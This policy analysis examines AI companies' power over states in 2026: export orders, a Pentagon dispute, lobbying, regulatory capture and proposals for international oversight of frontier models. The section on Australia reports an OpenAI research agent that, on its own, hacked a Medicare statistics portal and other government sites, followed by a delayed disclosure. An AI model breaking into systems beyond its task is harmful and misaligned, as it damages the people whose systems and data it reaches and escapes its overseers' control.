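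Walt's argument also applies best to the state where a company has its headquarters. France can fine OpenAI or keep it out of the French market, but it cannot order the company to supply a model. For most governments, the question is therefore how much power an American company has over them when that company is itself subject to the US government, which is stronger than they are.

### The four tests applied

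A geopolitical actor controls something states need, deals directly with heads of government, signs international texts and can refuse a state. Anthropic and OpenAI each met only part of this definition in June 2026:

| Test | Anthropic under the June order | OpenAI at Evian |
|---|---|---|
| Controls something states need | Partly | Partly |
| Deals directly with heads of government | Only outside the negotiations over the order | Yes, but with no known agreement |
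| Signs international texts | Yes, but none in this case | Yes, but none at Evian |
| Can refuse a state and bear the cost | No | Did not try |

Allied governments wanted Anthropic's Mythos 5 enough to lobby the White House for it. But from 12 June the US government decided who could have the model, and Anthropic could only decide how to comply. The company regained some control when the US order ended. If Anthropic itself chose to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in September, it had more power over Britain then than it did in June.

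Amodei sat opposite Trump at Evian, but Anthropic negotiated the return of its models with the commerce secretary. The outcome resembled a bargain, since Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and help with testing them. Only Anthropic could provide these, which gave it some leverage, though the Commerce Department could have kept the models offline for longer.

Anthropic complied with the order, so that case fails the refusal test. Its dispute with the Pentagon earlier that year is a better example of resistance. Fried recounts in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier company allowed to run its models on classified US networks. The Pentagon accepted the company's ban on using them for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude,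 Anthropic's model, for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation it had never before applied to an American company. Defence contractors then had to certify that they were not using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the designation in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it in April. According to Fried, Anthropic remained shut out of new Pentagon contracts but kept serving other federal agencies.

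The government and Anthropic each had a serious argument. CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* asks whether a state is truly sovereign if a private firm can limit its use of a decisive military technology. A commander cannot rely on a supplier that might suspend service in a crisis based on its own reading of a contract. Anthropic's position was that a developer shares responsibility for what customers do with its systems. To Segal, the designation appears intended to punish the company and intimidate others. He also notes that the US military was using Claude in its operations in Iran at the time, and most agencies got six months to switch, so the model was evidently hard to replace quickly.

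Anthropic therefore refused the world's most powerful government and stayed in business. It could do so because the Pentagon was a customer, and a company may turn down a customer's terms. The June order, by contrast, was a legal command, and breaking export-control law can be a crime. Anthropic also needed US courts to protect it from US officials, as a citizen or any other business does when resisting its own government. This fits Walt's picture of companies better than Bremmer's.

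OpenAI had an easier week at Evian. The leaders who met Altman separately treated him as an important supplier, but nobody has reported any agreement between them. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI would be "governed by the laws of the United States", which is a legal duty. He also expressed appreciation for the other democracies' sovereignty, but that did not commit the company to anything. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after only a request from the administration.

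Altman's description was also incomplete. A company that does business in another country, or whose software breaks into a computer there, can also come under that country's law, as happened to OpenAI the day after the lunch.

### The intrusion in Australia

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was using an internal agent without the safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

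The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read some of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, said this might be the first time an agent had chosen on its own to hack a government, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*.

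OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, while reviewing past tests after the Hugging Face break-in. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, early on 10 September, Australian time, 83 days after the intrusion. The email went to a public address for reporting security flaws.

The government was slow as well. Staff checked that inbox once a day and began work on the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, heard about it on 17 September, and the prime minister's office found out nine days after the email. Messages tabled in parliament show government staff were worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said Australia had expressed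 "extreme concern" to Altman and that the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the agent.

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

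In September 2025, a year before he apologised to Australia, Kwon had met Gallagher, who was also finance minister, at OpenAI's request to discuss AI projects and investment. The Australian Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* describes him as the leader of negotiations on OpenAI's "country partnerships", most recently with governments including the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Greece and Estonia.

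OpenAI's results on the four tests were mixed in this case. Australia's prime minister took his complaint to the company's chief executive, much as he might have complained to a foreign government about its hackers. Altman stayed away from the hearing, apparently without penalty. But the company sent a senior executive to Australia, promised to change its procedures and said it would accept new regulation. It evidently did not think it could ignore a country it hoped to do business with.

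### What a company owes a state that is not its own

An AI company's clearest duty to a state is not to break into its computers. Most countries already outlaw this, and Australia was considering whether the intrusion had broken its laws. But hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended. Kwon said the breaches were accidental, and nobody has shown otherwise. A court might still find a company careless if it gave an agent internet access and did not monitor it, but that would be a different kind of case from a hacking prosecution.

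The duty to warn was much less clear, and OpenAI handled it badly. Kwon told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone. This has some merit, because false alarms waste time and a company reviewing a huge number of old tests will find many doubtful cases. But anyone could have found the flaw in the Medicare portal while OpenAI checked its facts. The company only needed to say which server was vulnerable and how the agent had got in. Kwon accepted that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

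OpenAI also made a mistake by sending its report to a public inbox. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. A public inbox is the right place for a researcher to report a flaw in a government website, but OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own agent, and ministers had to decide whether to investigate the company. Altman could get meetings with heads of government at Evian, so his company could surely have contacted a minister directly.

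War on the Rocks' *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* criticises large technology companies for taking the privileges of state-like power without the responsibilities. The Australian case partly supports this criticism. International law is mostly about what states owe each other, and it gives Australia few direct claims against a Californian company. A parliament also has few practical ways to compel a witness who stays abroad. Much therefore depends on whether the company cares about its reputation and future business in the country. Australia is a rich democracy with sites for data centres, and a poorer state might have received the email without an apology.

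OpenAI's conduct improved. It told the committee that it now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm for unexpected internet use, and that it had reported another intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable case in Australia. It was fair to ask, because Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. The committee could not check either company's account against the original records.

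### How regulatory capture works

Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion if OpenAI had not sent its email. A government in that position depends on a company for basic facts about its own security. Officials also depend on developers for basic facts, though less dramatically, whenever they write rules about models that only the developers have examined closely.

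The usual worry about this dependence is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to shape the rules for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than the officials, and a few firms have most of the resources. Officials who recognise their own ignorance ask experts, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the answer.

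Capture can happen without corruption. An engineer may honestly tell a ministry that a test is impractical because it would be impractical at her company. If nobody else at the meeting has run such a test, the ministry will probably drop it. Capture can produce rules that are too weak, or rules so expensive to follow that small competitors give up.

The Sydney hearings had some of the conditions that can give AI companies power over a government. The committee needed the companies' help to understand the intrusions. That same week it heard evidence about copyright law, which AI companies wanted Australia to relax so that they could train models on books and music. The head of the Australian Recording Industry Association said artists would be "the roadkill in the rush to this AI deal". Anthropic's special envoy replied that the company had never tried to dictate to Australia on copyright.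 The intrusions and copyright are separate subjects in principle, but a government that wants investment and information from a company has a reason to avoid a dispute with it over copyright.

Eurasia Group argued in 2023 that regulating AI effectively would require giving major technology firms a formal role in making the rules. Such a role would give officials better information, but it would also make the firms' informal advantage permanent unless people with different interests and comparable expertise had the same role.

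### What the studies found

The most direct test is a study of what companies send to regulators. US federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the results against documents they had labelled by hand.

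Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture. Companies' comments contained less technical material than other people's, the opposite of what we would expect if companies captured agencies by flooding them with it. For comments of the same length, businesses cited fewer sources overall, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

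The study counted only citations and did not measure whether the agencies followed anyone's advice. A company that can explain its view to officials in person has less need to influence them through cited publications. It may also rely on unpublished facts about its own models. Self-citation was common in every group, and a few organisations accounted for more than half of it.

Research on other US regulation is mixed, according to a review by Tran and colleagues. Susan Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The agencies were often building a record that would stand up in court. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials,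 respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. People worry that AI developers could gain influence this way because they have the most data. However, the survey was about environmental rules and asked officials what they valued, not whether such comments changed their decisions.

In another study in the review, Yew and Judge argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the companies. The G7's record fits that description, because both its own code and the Seoul commitments are voluntary. But the members disagreed about regulating AI by law for their own reasons, and the US government opposed it on principle. The fact that the voluntary rules suit the companies does not by itself prove that the companies brought them about.

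### What the lobbying records add

Lobbying is easier to measure, and it has grown rapidly. Washington lobbying firms earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet and Meta accounted for 174 of them.

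The two specialist AI companies started late. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Its recent spending is much higher:

| Federal lobbying | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

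The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and the second-quarter figures from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic had overtaken Nvidia, a much larger company, which spent $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter. The biggest technology firms still spent more than either Anthropic or OpenAI.

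These sums show lobbying effort but are poor evidence of its success. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls in the second quarter of 2026 and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the same quarter, the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down Anthropic's newest models, then lifted the controls on the quarter's last day. The spending could have helped to end the controls, or the company could have spent more because it was in trouble, and the totals don't show which.

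The amounts are also small for companies of this size. The week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said its review of old test records was costing more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. At that rate, a week of the review cost more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in three months. The federal records leave out campaign donations and dealings with foreign governments, which may matter more. Musk's contribution to the 2024 election was about 90 times what the two companies spent on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

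### Who was missing at Evian

The outside guests named for the Evian lunch all came from companies. The published lists included no trade union, consumer group, university or independent testing laboratory, and no hospital or bank that had lost access to a model that week. The French presidency did consult civil society and unions through the G7's engagement groups, but they did not get two hours with the leaders. By comparison, the UN Security Council heard an academic researcher alongside Anthropic in 2023, and four civil society organisations signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

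The executives hardly mentioned jobs, perhaps partly because of who was invited. No union was at the lunch, although the leaders' own text brought up labour markets. Al Majalla describes the companies as seeking a seat in the room where governments write the rules. That seems right, but no government wrote any rules for frontier developers at that meeting.

Companies did not need a seat at the summit to have influence, either. Amazon and Nvidia were not on the guest list, but a report on Fable 5 by Amazon's researchers had led to the order that everyone at the summit was worried about, and every company there probably needed Nvidia's chips.

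### When companies ask for rules

The main evidence against capture is that some AI companies have asked for binding regulation, which an industry that simply wanted to be left alone would not do. Altman told the G7 leaders not to cede their responsibilities to labs like his. In Sydney, Kwon said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report breaches. Fried reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the Vatican in May 2026 that developers could not settle the ethical limits of their systems alone, because competition and money influence what they build.

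But regulation can help the companies that are already ahead. Al Majalla points out that giant companies can afford safety tests, audits and legal compliance more easily than small ones. How much this helps them depends on the rule.

A requirement to have every frontier model tested by outsiders before release would somewhat favour the leading developers, because the cost per model is about the same for rich and poor companies. Lawmakers can exempt less capable models, which protects most start-ups, but a challenger such as Mistral would meet the full cost just as it caught up. An exemption from competition law, such as the one Amodei wanted so that labs could coordinate on safety, would favour the leading developers more, because they could agree among themselves how fast to move and a newcomer might have no say.

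*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) responds to the worry about incumbents by arguing that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules and have had less need to invent new ones to keep rivals out. AI also threatens the income of other powerful groups, including lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies, which could capture an AI regulator too. For example, a medical association might persuade the regulator to ban a cheap and accurate diagnostic service, which would hurt AI companies and their customers.

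Companies' support for regulation would be more convincing if they backed a rule after it had hurt them. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, yet it objected when the US government blocked two of its own. The Oman Observer column mocks the company for welcoming oversight in general but protesting each time it is applied. Anthropic answers that it wants a transparent procedure set out in law, which the June letter was not. Both accounts fit the facts so far, because no government has yet used such a procedure to stop an Anthropic model.

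Australia may provide a better test. Its government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI says it would welcome a reporting duty, which would be easy to meet if a company only had to send a notice within, say, 48 hours of discovering an intrusion. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to write to Services Australia by mid-August, about four weeks earlier than it did. But the intrusion would still have gone unreported for almost two months, because OpenAI had not yet looked for it. A law that also required developers to search their records would be far more work for them, and a company that ran few tests would have fewer records to search than OpenAI.

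## What international arrangements have been proposed for frontier AI, and could they work?

In 2026, three AI executives and the Canadian government proposed plans to govern frontier AI internationally, but no new body existed by early December. The plans resemble older arrangements in finance and arms control, in which a few countries agreed on non-binding rules that many others came to follow. Those arrangements worked because the members controlled something outsiders needed or already had authority over the businesses involved. The United States has most of that control in frontier AI, so a similar group could start more easily without China than without the United States.

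### Three plans from the companies

Amodei published his plan on 11 June, the day before the US order against his company, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Altman followed with an article in the Financial Times on 1 July, and Hassabis with a blog post on 14 July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to set the terms. They disagreed about who should have the final say over a model.

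Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* sets out the most detailed procedure. It proposes an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers under federal oversight. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. The developer would give the model to the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception.

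At first, developers would take part voluntarily and help write the tests. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Once the procedure was shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The industry would provide most of the funding, but independent experts would sit on the board.

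The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) calls Demis Hassabis's proposed watchdog international, but he describes an American body whose work could later become a basis for international standards. He offers other governments no seats on it. Enforcement would depend on developers wanting to sell in the American market. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* finds no other reason in the plan for foreign companies to submit to American approval. A Chinese developer that gives its model away would lose little by not seeking approval, and Americans could still download the model from abroad.

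In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants governments to regulate frontier models as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those risks and with protections against political favouritism.

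Democracies would coordinate these rules through a coalition. Its members would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, help defend one another and reject the use of AI for repression. Amodei hopes the coalition would grow as the advantages of membership and the disadvantages of staying outside increased. He does not promise members access to frontier models in the essay, but he raised the idea at Evian six days later, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*.

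Altman has proposed a US-led forum that would set AI standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would include government representatives and independent experts, and would restrain the labs. One of his models for the forum is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

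That reward would work best on countries without a frontier developer. Kenya, for example, might adopt safety rules to get a better model for its hospitals, but the companies that most need rules already have the models. The nuclear bargain had a similar limit, because countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for civilian technology, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons.

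SiliconANGLE also points out that inspectors can examine a reactor or an aircraft but see little of what happens inside a data centre. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests tying the rules to computing power. Companies would report how they use their data centres, and an international agency would monitor the national regulators. Counting chips and the hours they ran could show how large a training run was, but not what the finished model could do.

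The three plans concentrate on release, but the summer's most serious incidents happened before release. OpenAI was running agents for its own tests and research when they broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. A review in the last 30 days before a product launch probably would not have prevented either break-in. Amodei's plan would at least make companies report serious incidents promptly, and Hassabis would let his proposed body coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

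Someone would also have to develop reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for an American law because it gives far more detail on how federal rules would override state ones than on how to measure a model, set a danger threshold or choose the assessors. The members of an international body would have to agree on how to do all three.

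### Canada's board and the network of institutes

In mid-September Carney suggested modelling an AI safety board on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and recommends rules. He chaired that board from 2011 to 2018. Narcity reports that Solomon, Carney's AI minister, said Canada's "technology stability board" would evaluate models before release to make sure they did what they were supposed to do. Solomon had also called a meeting of G20 ministers on safety, so Canada was not relying on the G7 alone.

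The job Solomon described differs from that of the FSB, which leaves the examination of individual banks to national supervisors. If the new board tested models itself, it would need laboratories, specialists and the developers' permission. If it worked like the FSB, it would need a national regulator in each member country to do the testing, and few countries have one for frontier models.

On 3 December Solomon said the need for a board had become more urgent but did not confirm that it would go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Days earlier, Canada had disclosed an apparent attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents. The attack strengthened the case for sharing warnings, but Canada was badly placed to persuade Washington after pulling out of trade talks with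 the United States in August.

Canada also backed a broader proposal. On 22 September, it and 19 other countries, including Germany, South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification", according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). The institution would also bring states together when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. France's proposed high-level group might have done some of this for the G7.

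One arrangement, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, already exists. It began in 2024 under another name, as a network of government AI safety institutes with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download, to learn how differences in method affected their results.

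The experts did not need Meta's permission for that exercise, but they would need the developer's permission to test a closed model such as Mythos 5. Although the network cannot order anyone to cooperate, it can help its members reach the same result when they test the same model. Any stronger body would also need consistent test results.

The five designs compare as follows:

| Design | Members | Powers | Companies' role | Enforcement |
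|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body (Hassabis) | United States first | Test models, possibly coordinate a slowdown | Pay for it, submit models, help write early tests | Voluntary, then a condition of entry to the US market |
| International forum (Altman) | Countries and companies, led by the United States | Set standards and analyse risks | Take part and accept its rules | Access to models |
| Coalition (Amodei) | Democracies first, others if they meet its standards | Coordinate regulation, chip exports and defence | Submit to tests under national law | National bans on releases, no chips for adversaries |
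| Technology stability board (Canada) | Not settled | Evaluate models before release | Not settled | None announced |
| Network of institutes | Ten at the start | Compare and improve tests | Provide access if they choose | None |

### Peer review in the Financial Stability Board

The G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis, by enlarging a forum that the G7 had created ten years earlier. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from its member countries, which include China. It cannot make law. Its members agree on a standard, and each country writes it into its own rules. Officials from other countries then review how well each country has done this and publish their findings.

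Since 2011 the board has also published a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. National regulators make those banks hold extra capital. The banks comply because their own regulators order them to, and the regulators have some reason to comply because their peers will check.

Peer review could improve AI regulation in the same way, but only in countries that already have some. No US agency can demand a frontier developer's records the way a bank supervisor can demand a bank's, and the White House accord has no legal force, so foreign reviewers would find few rules to assess. An AI board could more easily copy the list, by naming the developers whose failures would do the most harm abroad. Governments would then have an agreed set of companies to question first.

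### Listing by the Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force at its 1989 summit in Paris, with 16 members. The next year the task force published 40 recommendations for fighting money laundering. They are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Members evaluate one another, and the task force lists countries with serious failings. Banks elsewhere check payments from listed countries more closely, and in the worst cases the task force asks governments to require this.

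The threat worked on Seychelles, which passed a law in 1995 that gave anyone who invested $10 million there immunity from most prosecution. The task force told banks to scrutinise business with the country. Seychelles never brought the law into force and repealed it in 2000.

An AI task force could list developers that refuse outside tests, or countries that shelter them. Hospitals, banks and cloud companies in member countries would then have to make extra checks before using those developers' models. Listing could hurt a start-up that needs foreign customers or a small country that wants to host data centres. It would have less effect on a developer with a huge home market, and would do almost nothing to stop people from downloading a free model.

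The task force has also found it harder to punish a large country than a small one. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country, although Ukraine had asked it to.

### Export licences and missile technology

In 1987, the G7 countries also founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement with no treaty or inspectorate. The members keep a common list of missile parts and technologies, and each uses its own licensing law to control exports. They are strictest with complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whose export they rarely approve. A member that refuses a licence tells the others, who are expected to consult it before approving a sale of the same item.

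The Missile Technology Control Regime now has 35 members. It made missiles slower and more expensive to develop, but it did not stop North Korea or Iran from building them. China never joined, though in 1992 it promised to observe the regime's guidelines in return for an end to American sanctions on some of its companies. The next year, the United States imposed sanctions again over Chinese missile exports to Pakistan.

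Advanced chips suit this kind of control because only a few companies can make them, using machines that come largely from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Allies therefore have more to contribute to the coalition Amodei describes on chips than on models. The United States has also controlled chip exports on its own. On 16 November it announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule, which exempts companies headquartered in the United States, is meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in other countries.

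Chip controls can slow the training of new models, but they do little once someone has stolen or published a finished model's weights. Governments also lack a simple threshold like the one used in missile controls, a 500-kilogram payload carried 300 kilometres. Amodei's threshold, computing power, is fairly easy to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Hassabis's benchmarks come closer to measuring what governments want to know, but he expects testers to update them about every three months.

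### Which developers the current arrangements cover

Some leading developers have not joined the existing arrangements, which is a separate problem from whether companies keep their promises. The table shows which of 13 leading developers had joined each of three existing arrangements by the end of November 2026. The four Chinese companies are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Zhipu.

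| Developer | Hiroshima reporting, version 2.0 | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (including Google DeepMind) | Probably | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Pledged | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Pledged | No | No |
| DeepSeek | Not eligible | No | No |
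| Alibaba | Not eligible | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | Not eligible | No | No |
| Zhipu | Not eligible | No | No |

If the unnamed American report is Google's, each arrangement covers five of the 13 developers, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have joined all three. Meta and xAI have made promises only to the US government. If one of their agents broke into a Canadian hospital, the company would have no commitment under these three texts to warn Canada. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to share information on incidents, but without a deadline.

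The Chinese developers are missing partly because the OECD's rules and the White House accord gave them no way to join. Zhipu did sign the Seoul commitments in 2024 but never published the safety framework they called for.

### A club without China

Bitter argues that the G7's work with AI companies leaves its claim to universal legitimacy unsettled because it excludes China. The exclusion is also a practical problem, because Chinese developers release some of their best models for free. An attacker refused help by an American model could use a Chinese one once it was good enough. An American developer waiting 30 days for a test would also worry about Chinese rivals that didn't have to.

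Even so, a smaller club could cover the cases that have alarmed governments most. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal belonged to an American company, and Mythos is American too. If Chinese developers reached the same abilities some months later, banks and power companies could use that time to repair their systems. The club would have to repeat this process for each new generation of models, but it could start without China's agreement.

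The precedents in finance also suggest that a group can add China later. China joined the Financial Action Task Force in 2007, 18 years after the G7 created it. The G7 already talks to China about other subjects. Macron said that G7 members and partners held a videoconference with China on 11 June 2026 about global economic imbalances, the first such meeting in over 20 years.

How a coalition treats outsiders would affect whether they want to join later. An essay in Lawfare proposes that the United States offer other countries a credible share in the economic gains from AI, as an alternative to China's development programmes. Poorer countries might find that more attractive than a threat to withhold chips. According to ITPro, China has called for a global organisation open to every country. It is unlikely to accept standards written by a coalition designed to keep it behind.

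The United States has been dealing with China separately. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said then that he especially wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The first session took place in September as part of regular trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

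At their Washington summit later that month, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. The channel could prevent either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. For example, if American AI agents got into a Chinese power grid during a test that went wrong, Beijing might think the intrusion was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was accidental.

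Most of what followed was discussion of future work. Bessent said in a November speech that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for more coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed "globalist" regulation and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The details of the incident channel were still to come.

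Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, said the channel depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. A stolen model, a hacked ministry and a market crash might all count, and each would concern different officials. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The dialogue has therefore not filled the gap that a Western club would leave, but it weakens the argument that such a club would end cooperation with China. The two presidents met in Shenzhen even though the new chip rule had come three days earlier and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that they were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

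### A club without the United States

An international arrangement would be harder to make work without the United States, because its government can order most of the leading developers to cooperate or forbid them to share a model with foreigners. OpenAI argues that the government also has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no private company can match. Trump told the UN in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Karadeglija reports. He might accept an American body like the one Hassabis proposed, but his administration has also resisted creating a strong domestic regulator.

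A club can put pressure on its strongest member, though the results may be slow and temporary. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force gave the United States its lowest grade on transparency about who owns companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring many companies to report their owners to the government, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

The EU can act faster, because its law applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Developers may also find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to run two sets of safety procedures, which Bradford named the "Brussels effect".

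This has already brought in companies that did not sign the Paris Call. In 2025 Amazon and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act, as did Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. The code gave these companies a convenient way to meet duties they already had, which the Call did not.

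European law has less effect on a model that its developer keeps out of Europe. A company could delay a European release or, like Anthropic with Mythos 5, choose which organisations to supply. The Commission might then have little power over the models that worried it most.

Company signatures can extend a club's reach a little further. If OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results in the common format promised in the Paris Call, other governments and customers could ask Google and Meta for the same. OpenAI says it will also develop voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support". But analysts writing for Brookings advised the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable, according to SiliconANGLE.

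The companies can only keep promises that American law allows them to keep. While the June order was in force, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to let a British tester use Mythos 5, regardless of any agreement it had signed with Britain.
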